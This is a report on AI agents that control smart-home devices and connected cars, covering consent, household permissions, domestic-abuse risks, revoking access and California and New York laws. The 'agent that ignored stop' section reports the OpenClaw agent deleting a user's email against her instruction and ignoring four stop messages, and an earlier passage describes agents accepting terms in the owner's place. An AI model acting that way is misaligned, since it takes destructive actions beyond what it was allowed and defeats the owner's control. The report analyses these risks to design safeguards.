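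### Which faults could recur with an agent

Bundling is the fault most likely to recur, because some permissions are already bundled. Tesla uses one permission for both warming the car and unlocking it, much as GM used one sign-up for both crash assistance and driving scores. None of the settlements requires carmakers to apply the FTC's rule on separate consent to actions as well as data, but a carmaker that did so would ask the parent separately about the heater, the locks and location history.

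Someone other than the owner could also give the consent. Connecting an agent normally requires the owner to log in to their account with the carmaker, which makes it harder for a dealer to do it secretly. But a salesperson helping the customer at handover could set up the connection on the customer's phone, especially if the agent's provider paid for each new connection. The carmaker would then receive a genuine login and a valid token, and could not tell whether the owner or the salesperson had approved the connection.

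An agent could accept terms in the owner's place, as GM's dealers did. Google already suggests that people have an agent configure the consent screen for its home platform, and agents that operate a browser can press "agree" like any other button. An agent told to "get the car connected" would, like the dealers, have a reason to accept any terms that block the task. The obvious safeguard is a fixed rule that an agent may never accept terms or widen its own permissions, and must leave both to the owner.

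New uses are harder to prevent, because they may begin years after setup. Suppose the agent's provider keeps a log of every command. The entries for the family's trip show the car warming at 6:40 on a Friday, and a year of entries shows when the household leaves, how often it travels and whether anybody starts the car at 2 a.m. An insurer could find that useful. The parent agreed to let the provider use the log to warm the car, just as GM's customers had wanted crash assistance or advice on their driving.

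GM's settlements would not protect the parent from this, even in a GM car, because they bind GM and the log belongs to another company. California's limits on purpose and retention could apply to that company if it is large enough to fall under the state's privacy law, but many states have no equivalent. A household can reduce the risk by choosing a provider that deletes its logs after a few days, because deleted logs cannot be sold later.

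Mistakes about who did what could also recur. If the daughter borrows the parent's phone and asks the agent to start the car late at night, the log will show the parent's account. Twenty-eight of the Georgia plaintiffs say the brokers' reports contained similar mistakes about them. An agent's log could be even more misleading because some entries record decisions that nobody in the household made. If an agent misreads a calendar and warms the car at 5 a.m., the family could appear to drive regularly at night.

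The comparison is weakest for physical actions. A regulator that imposes a fine and a data-deletion order two years later can do little about a bag stolen from an unlocked car.

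## Studies of household members, guests and abused partners

The drivers in the GM cases owned their cars, but a home agent also acts on people who have no account, such as a daughter, a babysitter, or a partner who moved in after the setup. The account holder's login is technically enough to authorise everything the agent does to them. Researchers have asked households who should control shared devices and whose agreement matters, but the main studies did not involve AI agents.

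### What people would let others do

For *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (2018), He, Golla and colleagues surveyed 425 American adults online. Each participant considered one of 22 capabilities, meaning one action on one device, such as ordering goods through a voice assistant. They said whether it should be available always, sometimes or never to each of a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

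Answers varied widely between functions of the same device. Averaged across the six relationships, 32.5% of respondents would never let the other person play music on a voice assistant, but 59.7% would never let them order goods. With a smart lock, 25.6% would never let the other person answer the door, and 76.8% would never let them delete the lock's records. These answers support separate permissions for a car's heater and its locks.

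Relationships mattered just as much. On average, 93.5% of participants would always give a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter and 0.7% for a neighbour. But participants were more willing to let a babysitter than a visiting relative watch live video, because the babysitter might need it to look after a child.

He and colleagues used the answers to propose default rules, including:

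- Anyone at home may adjust the lights.
- A spouse may do everything except delete records.
- Young children may use devices only under supervision.
- Visitors may use devices only while they are in the house, and never the locks or cameras.

These defaults are based on small groups. Dividing 425 people among 22 capabilities leaves about 19 for each, so the 5.3% who would always let a teenager order goods were probably one person. The situations were also hypothetical. Participants answered as the people in charge, for example saying whether a babysitter should see the camera feed, so the results don't include babysitters' views on being filmed by the family.

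### What households did with the controls

For *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app that offered many of the restrictions people say they want. It could limit a device to certain people or to people nearby, or let children use it only with an adult present. Someone without access could ask a more privileged user for permission on the spot. Seven households in the Seattle area, with 19 active participants, used the app for three to four weeks.

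Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then chose the least restrictive settings. The exception was a group of roommates who let only the occupant of each bedroom control its lights, and none ever tried to switch on another's light. Participants mostly said they trusted each other. Several also wanted to turn off a forgotten light from elsewhere, which a rule limiting control to people nearby would have prevented.

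The wishes in the earlier survey may still have been sincere. The households in this study were generally cooperative, had volunteered and had chosen their own devices, many of them lights. They might have kept more restrictions on a front door. But designers should not expect a family to maintain detailed rules just because its members approve of the idea.

Trust between people protects them less once an agent acts for one of them. A roommate who would never touch someone else's lamp might tell an agent to "turn everything off" before leaving, and the agent may not know to leave that lamp alone. One family found that its Amazon Echo bypassed the app's restrictions. The mother used this to let her mother-in-law control the home without installing the app, but anyone else who could speak to the Echo had the same access.

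The person who sets up a system can restrict other adults too. One woman gave her husband the app's "child" role because he had accidentally connected some devices several times. Her reason was understandable and he may not have minded, but the software would also have let her restrict him to get her way in a dispute.

Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), in *Control in Context*, found that households switch between ways of controlling their devices. They analysed 43 survey responses from people with at least four devices and interviewed eight of the respondents. People with more devices relied more on a central app or voice assistant. They still used a manufacturer's app for detailed settings, and often used the device itself when something failed. In the survey, 65% had experienced a device failing to work as intended, and half of the participants restarted the device when fixing a problem.

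Each way of controlling a device can have its own permissions. One interviewee's wife could not change routines he had created in a manufacturer's app because they belonged to his account. The daughter may face the same problem if an agent creates a heating schedule under the parent's account. She can turn up a wall thermostat if the home has one, but the agent may turn it down again. Zaidi and colleagues recruited device owners, so their study provides less evidence about people who depend on someone else's account.

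### Consent from people who did not choose the device

Chiang, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *More than just informed*, examined what makes data collection acceptable when it affects incidental users. They recruited 360 people who broadly matched the American adult population. Each participant read three short stories, such as one about a plumber working near a smart speaker, and rated the data collection from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 7 (totally acceptable). Participants then learned that one element of consent was missing and rated the data collection again.

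The six elements were freedom from pressure, the ability to delete the data, information, enthusiasm, a say in the details, and an easy way to stop the collection. The average rating fell from 4.44 to 3.67 when one was missing. Pressure lowered ratings the most, by 1.4 points, while having no say in details such as what the device recorded lowered them by 0.4. The rating did not change in 58% of cases, perhaps partly because some participants had already assumed the element was missing.

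Being told about a device is therefore not enough. The daughter may know that an agent tracks the car and still feel unable to object, because her parents decide whether she gets a lift. Her consent would then be informed but would not meet the condition that mattered most in the survey.

Ratings also fell further in the stories about people who lived close together. The largest drop, 1.5 points, came when a husband installed a motion sensor in the living room where his wife worked. That was the only story with a motion sensor, so the drop could be due to the marriage, the device or both. The researchers also put next-door neighbours in the same category as the couple, so the results for that category are an imprecise guide to families.

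Of the participants, 78% held the device's owner very responsible for obtaining consent, and 81% said the incidental user was not responsible at all. They disagreed about manufacturers, with 28% calling them very responsible and 32% not responsible. Someone who connects an agent should therefore tell a babysitter about it without waiting to be asked, although the survey covered data collection and not an agent's actions.

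Smart home users differ on who is responsible for security and privacy. *Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions* (Haney, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 401 American users for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each answered about one type of device. Depending on the type, 53% to 74% considered themselves mostly or completely responsible for its security, 51% to 56% said this of the manufacturer, and 23% to 35% said it of the government. A larger share, 65% to 75%, thought manufacturers should be mostly or completely responsible.

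These findings are compatible, because an owner is in the best position to tell a guest about a camera but cannot repair a flaw in its maker's servers. The NIST survey, from February 2022, had no question about how much responsibility people had towards others in the home. Among its respondents, 39% used the devices but did not administer them, so a large minority of active users already depend on someone else's settings.

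*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in Britain, found that workers whose employers monitored them often managed the devices in their own homes. One participant considered the neighbours' privacy when setting them up. In some families, gender also affected who had control. Another participant described a man who believed he should control the cameras because he saw himself as head of the family.

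### Assistants that serve several people

An assistant built for one person can easily mix people up when several use it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies published up to September 2026. The problems it reports include assistants attributing one person's history to another in homes and shared cars, and mistaking a similar-sounding speaker for the main user. An agent that made the second mistake could accept a visitor's command as the main user's.

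Shared histories also changed how people treated each other. Some people who shared an account deleted their conversations or left out sensitive details because others might read them. Some used the history to check whether the others were following the rules, and private questions about a disagreement could later come up in an argument. Parents also read their children's histories. A home agent's history could be more revealing, because it would show what each person asked and when they came and went.

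Language models have trouble with conflicting requests partly because their training conversations usually label everything a human writes as coming from one "user", even when several people are speaking. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on invented workplace cases in which each person had a level of authority from 1 to 10. In one test, the model had to choose which requests to follow and then carry them out.

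Conflict between users made nearly all the models less accurate. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. Some models also became worse at keeping confidential information from people who should not see it. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 but was much less helpful to people entitled to the information, scoring 60.4.

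A family has no agreed scale of authority for a model to apply. A model that ranked the parent at 10 and the daughter at 3 might pass Yang and colleagues' test by turning down the daughter's heating. Yang and colleagues state that their fixed ranking is a test setting, not a recommendation. They argue that authority should come from explicit rules based on things like ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest a decision.

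Giving everyone a separate agent would not settle the disagreement. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) points out that poorly coordinated agents can also conflict, for example when a child and a neurodivergent person need different lighting. The agents could bargain, but someone would still have to decide what happens when they fail to agree.

There is little evidence about families specifically. The studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed described 118 cases of risk, six concerning households and one concerning vehicles. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118. These counts measure what researchers have studied, so they don't show that homes are safer than offices.

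### When the account holder is the danger

An abuser may have bought and installed the devices and may hold the only administrator account. Zeng and Roesner cite reports that abusers have harassed their victims by operating devices remotely and disguising this as automatic behaviour. Chiang and colleagues cite reports of abusers using devices to make a home unpleasant to live in. These reports show that such abuse happens but not how often. Zeng and Roesner deliberately excluded abusive households from their trial, so its finding that trust usually makes restrictions unnecessary does not apply to those households.

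The server accepts an abuser's commands because they carry the account holder's valid token. It does not check why someone wants the heating off or who is in the house. An abuser who owns the car can also let an agent read its location and then follow a partner, without exploiting a security flaw like the one at Subaru.

Requiring every adult in the home to approve the agent would help some people. But an abuser could pressure a partner into approving it, or approve it from the partner's phone. The company running the platform would then have two approvals on record and be even less likely to suspect abuse.

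An agent would make this kind of control easier. An abuser would no longer have to watch an app or write a routine, and could say, "Tell me when she leaves" or "Keep the house cold until I get back." An agent that can tell parents what their children did after coming home can report on a partner too. The abuser could also blame the agent for a cold house or a locked door, and the agent would in fact have sent the command.

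Models could refuse openly abusive requests, although even the best model in the tests of harmful requests sometimes complied. Many of an abuser's requests would also look ordinary. "Lock the doors at eight" is a sensible instruction in most homes, and a model could not tell from the words alone that someone is trying to keep a partner in or out.

A log can help a victim prove what is happening. Zeng and Roesner's app sent notifications naming the device, the change and the person or process responsible. However, a limitation in SmartThings meant that the app could show only "Triggered by an automation or manually" for changes made by automations, by other apps or by hand. That message would not expose an abuser who disguised remote control as automatic behaviour. An agent's log would need to record whose request led to each command, even if the request was made weeks earlier.

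The same log can endanger the victim if the abuser can read it, because it may show when the front door opened or that the car stopped outside a solicitor's office. He and colleagues propose that, by default, nobody should be able to delete a lock's records, although 68.4% of participants would always let a spouse do so. That rule would stop an abuser from destroying evidence, but a victim would also be unable to remove a record of where they had been.

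Alerts create a similar risk more quickly. Telling everyone in the household that the locks have changed could warn a victim who is about to be shut out, but it could also tell an abuser that the victim is leaving in time for the abuser to intervene. The option to ask a more privileged user for permission seems considerate in a cooperative family, but it would require a victim to ask the abuser to open the door.

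A platform could give each resident a private view of the actions that affected them, without notifying the account holder when the resident opens it. The platform would then have to decide who counts as a resident, and a stalker might claim to be one. It would also have to avoid sending the victim messages that the abuser could see on a shared tablet. Private access would not depend on the abuser's cooperation, but the abuser could still send commands. Preventing that would require a way to cut off the abuser's access.

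The default for spouses is harder to choose. Full access suits the 93.5% who chose it and can stop one partner from monopolising the home's controls, but it also gives an abusive spouse access to devices that the victim bought. In the NIST survey, about 46% of participants were moderately or extremely concerned about tracking that leads to physical harm, so non-specialists worry about this too.

### An owner, a second driver and a passenger

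Suppose the parent owns the family's car, the parent's partner also drives it, and the 16-year-old daughter travels as a passenger. The parent wants an agent to read the car's location and control its locks. The partner doesn't want a record of every journey. The daughter objects to that record and to live tracking, and she doesn't want anyone to lock the doors remotely while she is inside. The outcome depends on the rule the family uses:

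| What the agent would do | Who agrees | Owner decides | Majority | Anyone can veto | Separate rule for each capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current location | Parent and partner | Yes | Yes | No | If the driver agrees and the passengers know |
| Keep a history of journeys | Parent | Yes | No | No | Only if all regular users agree, so no |
| Lock the car when it is parked and empty | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
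| Lock the doors with someone inside | Parent and partner | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the people inside agree |

Letting the owner decide is simple, fits how accounts already work, and seems fair because the owner pays for the car and may have to answer for what the agent does. But the people who held owners responsible for consent meant that owners should get it from others, not that owners may decide for them. Under this rule, the agent would also do whatever an abusive owner asks.

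Majority voting lets the partner and daughter block the journey history, but only if the family votes on each function separately. If the agent offers all four functions as a package, the partner may accept it to get the three they want. It then passes by two votes to one, and the agent keeps a history that two of the three people oppose. Even with separate votes, two people can decide that an agent may lock a third person in. In a household of only two adults, any disagreement would produce a tie.

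In this example, a veto protects the daughter best and gives the most weight to the person with the least power. It also lets a teenager block live location, which her parents may reasonably want when she is out late. If every passenger has a veto, the family has to ask each friend who gets a lift. An abuser could also use a veto, for example to stop a partner from sharing the car's location with a relative, and a victim may be too frightened to use one.

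Letting anyone veto a change protects people only if the agent starts without access and any of them can withdraw their agreement later. If the agent already tracks the car, for example, the parent can veto turning the tracking off.

Setting separate rules for each capability comes closest to letting the people an action could harm decide whether to allow it. Locking an empty car harms almost nobody, so it needs little agreement. A record of the car's journeys affects everyone who regularly uses it, and locking a door most affects whoever is behind it. Separate rules also fit the finding that people's judgments vary between capabilities of the same device.

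However, these rules are harder to operate. A seat sensor may show that someone is in the car, but not who it is or whether they agreed. The Seattle households abandoned much simpler restrictions within days, so few families would write these rules themselves, and carmakers would have to supply them as defaults. The owner could still change most of them, but should not be able to stop passengers from opening the door by hand from inside, because a frightened passenger cannot wait for the family to agree.

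None of the household studies tested these four rules. Researchers who do so will need to hear from the daughter without her parents in the room. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) interviewed a parent and a child aged 13 to 15 separately about imagined agents, then brought the family together a week later for two hours to discuss what data an agent should share. A trial with a real car could begin the same way and then record whether the daughter ever used her right to refuse.

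## Withdrawing permission and stopping an action

Someone who can veto an agent's access also needs a way to withdraw consent after the agent has started. On Friday at 7:10, the daughter texts her parents from the house that the heating has just dropped to 14 degrees and the panel by the door shows the alarm will arm in five minutes. One parent pulls over, opens the agent's app and taps "Disconnect". The parent may want four different things, and the button reliably does only one of them.

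| What the parent wants | What it means on Friday | Does disconnecting the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the action under way | Cancel the alarm before 7:15 | Only if the platform also cancels what the agent has scheduled |
| Undo its effect | Turn the heating back up | No |
| Prevent future actions | Keep the agent away from the car next weekend | Yes, once every copy of its access has stopped working |
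| End the use of data already collected | Delete the calendar entry and the record of when the house is empty | No, the agent's provider has to do this |

Disconnecting first can make the other three harder. The agent can no longer turn the heating back up, and if the parent also deletes the agent's history, nobody can check what else it changed. It is usually better to stop the agent, check what it did, reverse what needs reversing, disconnect it, and delete its data last. Few people would work out this order at the side of a road, so the app should lead them through it.

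*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the effect of withdrawing permission depends on how far a command has got. If the agent has not sent it, cancelling the agent's access is enough. After that, only the service carrying out the command can cancel it. Suppose the agent tells the carmaker to unlock a car that is in an underground car park with no signal. If a parent cancels the agent's access a minute later, the command may still be waiting on the carmaker's server, and the car could unlock when it next connects. The message "access removed" would not show whether the doors are unlocked, so the app should also display the state of the car.

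### An agent that ignored "stop"

An AI agent kept deleting the email of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Willison (2026) reproduces her February 2026 posts about it, with a screenshot of the conversation. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can handle. Yue says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

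In the screenshot, Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and repeated this in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to move nearly everything older than 15 February to the trash. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored four new messages. Perhaps it read messages only between batches of commands. Either way, the instruction to wait and the order to stop were text for the model to interpret. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* concludes from this incident that a person who steps in after an agent has started may be too late. One incident does not show how often this happens, and newer versions may handle it better.

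A home can stop an agent without depending on the model's cooperation. In the earlier example with three rules for the trip, a checking program holds the tokens and passes on the agent's commands. A stop button connected to that program would block every later command, even if the model never detected the press. The daughter has no account, so she would need the button on a wall panel.

Yue had also come to trust OpenClaw after it worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. A family that tries out an agent on two lamps could become overconfident in the same way.

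### Manual controls and safe states

A key, a light switch or a dial on the wall still works when the agent, the account or the internet connection fails. The daughter can turn up the thermostat by hand and enter the alarm code without knowing what the agent was trying to do. But this helps her only if the agent doesn't undo her changes. A platform could stop the agent from changing a device for, say, four hours after somebody adjusts it by hand, which would give the family time to settle the disagreement.

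People inside a car also need a manual way out. An announcement from Rep. Robin Kelly's office, *Rep. Kelly's SAFE Exit Act passes committee* (2026), says at least 15 people have died in Teslas because the doors did not open after a crash. Kelly's bill would create the first federal standard for electric car doors in the United States. The count comes from the bill's sponsor, and the announcement attributes the deaths to the doors, not to AI agents. But an agent that controls the locks adds another way for software to trap someone, and a mechanical handle protects against both door failures and agent errors.

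Devices need a safe state to return to when their instructions stop. An oven should switch off, but heating should hold a minimum temperature so that the pipes do not freeze. A front door should stay locked from the outside but still be possible to open by hand from the inside.

Stopping everything the moment a user says "stop" can be dangerous. An agent might air a house in January by turning off the heating and opening the windows, planning to reverse both after ten minutes. If the user stops it after five and the software just halts, the windows stay open and the heating stays off. In a moving car, software that controls the steering should keep control until the driver has taken over or the car has slowed to a stop in a safe place, even if the user says "stop" in the middle of a bend. For these actions, an agent told to stop must start nothing new and return to a safe state.

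Some actions, such as a garage door closing on a child, should stop or reverse at once. The maker should decide in advance what the stop button does for each action, because leaving the choice to the agent would mean relying on the same judgement that made the user press the button.

### Preventing future actions

In the Google Home app, a household can remove another app's access for the whole home, for one person, or for one controller, such as a phone somebody no longer has. Someone who removes that app through their Google Account withdraws only their own link, and Google warns that other household members who connected the same app will still have access through it.

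Google also states that automations created by a removed app "will no longer run as expected". A family can't tell from this what their heating will do. Suppose the agent created one automation to turn the heating down on Friday and another to turn it up on Sunday. If a parent removes the agent's access on Saturday, the Sunday automation may not run, and the family may come home to a cold house. Before removing an agent, families should check the list of automations and recreate any they still need. A platform could prompt them to do this.

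An agent often holds a short-lived access token for sending commands and a longer-lived refresh token for getting new access tokens. Cancelling only the access token achieves little, because the agent can get another. *Engineering Lessons from Authorized YouTube-to-Blockchain Content Replication at Scale* (2026) notes that Google's refresh tokens expire after six months without use. This eventually cuts off an agent that has stopped using its token, but one that checks the thermostat every morning could keep its access for years after the family has forgotten about it.

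Removing access can also take longer than the app suggests. Janes, Crawford and OConnor (2020), in *Never Ending Story*, tested 19 popular cameras and doorbells. They opened the live video on one phone, then used another to change the password or remove the first user. Sixteen of the devices had a flaw that let someone keep access. Thirteen of the 19 allowed separate accounts, and eight of those still showed video to the removed user after half an hour.

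Removed users usually kept their access because one server managed the list of users while another delivered the video and accepted a token until it expired. A SmartThings video token lasted 24 hours, so a removed user could have kept watching the house for up to a day. Twelve of the apps also showed an incorrect list of the people with access, so an owner who checked would have been falsely reassured. The Arlo, Blink and D-Link cameras cut off access immediately with no noticeable loss of speed, which suggests that the others could have done so too.

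These products were on sale in 2019, and their makers may have fixed the flaws since. Restarting the router does not reliably avoid such delays. *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025) found that existing logins survived a restart on every device tested.

Withdrawing permission becomes harder when one service passes access to another. Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Shattered Chain of Trust*, studied how home platforms do this. In one case, a user still controlled a device after the permission was revoked, according to Dark Reading's *Security Gaps in IoT Access Control Threaten Devices and Users*. Xing, one of the researchers, gave the example of an Airbnb guest who could still open a smart lock after checking out.

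*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that cancelling an AI agent's first token does not necessarily cancel other tokens it has obtained or stop jobs it has started. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation "largely unsolved" for agents that pass on tokens that work offline. It recommends limiting the number of operations an agent may carry out. If a parent allows six commands for a trip and the agent has used four, at most two more can go through, however late the cancellation arrives. The agent and all its helpers must share one limit, since two helpers with six commands each could send twelve.

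Some devices, such as door locks, have to work even when the internet connection fails, so they keep their own record of who may operate them. That record may not match the one on the company's server. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) describes such a mismatch on Tuya's platform, which connects devices from many makers. After the owner removed a user in the Tuya app, the server refused that person's commands, but the device still accepted them locally.

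Waiting for a device's credentials to expire does not solve the problem either. In *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, Nino, Minning and Guan (2026) examined Matter, a standard that lets devices from different makers work together. In their experiments, the credentials identifying a device on the home's network lasted more than ten years by default. An app could at least tell the owner which devices have not yet received the change in permissions, with a message such as "Removed from your account. The front door lock has not updated."

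Families also need to end their own access when they sell or give away a device. *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (2018), which examined five home platforms, explains that the owner should both reset the device to clear it and unlink it from their account to clear the server's record of who owns it. The study also found that servers did not check which account a device belonged to when the device logged in, so following these steps might not have been enough. If the home uses an agent, the seller also has to remove the device from those the agent can control.

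### Ending the use of collected data

Cancelling a token does not affect the copies of data the agent's provider already has. Since 25 May 2018, the GDPR has required that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) explains that, according to regulators' guidance, people should be able to withdraw consent in the same place they gave it, and with no more steps. A parent who connected an agent with a few taps should not have to write to the company to withdraw.

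After consent is withdrawn, the company must stop using the data and delete it unless it has another legal basis for keeping it, even if the person does not ask for deletion. The company might claim another basis for some records, such as needing a log to investigate break-ins. It could therefore still have a record of the trip after the parent has properly withdrawn consent.

Websites have had years to build this, and many do it badly. Between March and June 2024, Kancherla and colleagues examined 158 of the 200 most popular sites:

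- On 32 sites, users had to withdraw through a different page or medium from the one where they had agreed.
- On 33, finding the option took at least two steps, although accepting had taken none.
- Of 120 sites checked for cookies, 69 did not stop using advertising and analytics cookies after the user withdrew.

In a larger sample of sites that use standard consent software, 101 told outside companies that a user had accepted but failed to tell them when the user withdrew consent. Researchers identified these as potential violations, and no court has ruled on them. Households could face a similar problem, because an agent may send a calendar entry to several services. GM's settlement requires the company to ask recipients to delete data, but the researchers found that regulators had no specific rules on how websites should tell third parties about a withdrawal.

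### Ending another person's access

A victim of abuse may need to end access that somebody else controls. Laws in California and New York now require carmakers to cut off another person's remote access to a car within two business days of a valid request. California has a similar law for home devices, but companies can comply by explaining how to reset the device without a password.

| | California, cars (SB 1394) | New York, cars | California, home devices (SB 50) |
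|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 July 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| What the person must show | Legal possession of the car | Legal possession, and a written statement that they are a victim of domestic violence | A record of the abuse, and exclusive possession or control of the device |
| Maximum civil penalty | None specified | $500 per violation | $2,500 per device |

The dates for the car laws come from IAPP's *New state laws protect abuse survivors from misuse of vehicle connectivity*, and the date for SB 50 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*.

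The conditions a requester must meet matter as much as the deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Connected vehicle service; domestic violence victims* (2025), proof that the victim was married to the owner when they got the car can be enough. In California, a victim whose name is not on the title usually needs a court order. California does not ask for evidence of abuse, which makes requests simpler and should also let the buyer of a used car cut off its previous owner. But an abuser who is the only one on the title could use the same process against the victim.

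The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) forbids companies from telling an abuser that they have removed the abuser's access. Any reset method they offer must also work for someone standing next to the device. That helps a victim who has never had the password, although an abuser still living in the home could presumably reset the device too. The law does not cover devices more than ten years old or ones the company no longer supports.

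If a victim sends a complete request on Friday, the carmaker's two business days run until Tuesday, and the abuser may be able to follow the car all weekend. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 719* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the car law, says the most dangerous time for someone with a violent partner is when they decide to leave. SB 1394 therefore also required a control inside the car that lets the driver turn off location access at once, without alerting the account holder.

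Carmakers had to add this control by 1 July 2026 to existing cars that could receive the necessary software. The day before, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 719, which took effect immediately. The new deadlines, in the text that GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026) reproduces, are:

- **Model year 2027 and older:** 1 July 2027, unless "technologically infeasible".
- **Model years 2028 to 2030:** as soon as practicable after the sale, with the same exception.
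- **Model year 2031 onwards:** all cars with remote location access.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, had warned that carmakers might have to suspend sales in California without the change. Its *Automakers Warn Vehicle Sales in California at Risk Without Immediate Action* (2026) argued that engineers begin work on a model seven or eight years before it reaches the road, and that a rushed update could interfere with emergency services. The Consumer Federation of California, a co-sponsor of SB 1394, objected that carmakers could decide for themselves what is infeasible, according to Davis Vanguard (2026). The CalMatters commentary *Tech devices in California's new cars create thorny political issues* (2026) concluded that nobody can say when, "if ever", cars will have the control.

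The two-day rule remains in force. While lobbying for the delay, the association said carmakers had already set up the online request process, but it gave no figures for how many requests companies receive or complete on time. In May 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a package that included a federal bill to give survivors in every state a similar right, but the bill still needed votes in both chambers.

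SB 1394 covered "any capability" that a carmaker provides for getting data from a car or sending it commands remotely. SB 719 changed the definition to cover a mobile app provided by the carmaker or on its behalf. The new definition might not cover an abuser's agent from another company, even if the agent can locate and unlock the same car. New York's law more clearly includes an agent because it covers "any technology" that lets someone track or operate the car. A carmaker in either state could avoid the problem by cancelling every token linked to the abuser's account when it closes the app's access, and confirming this to the victim.
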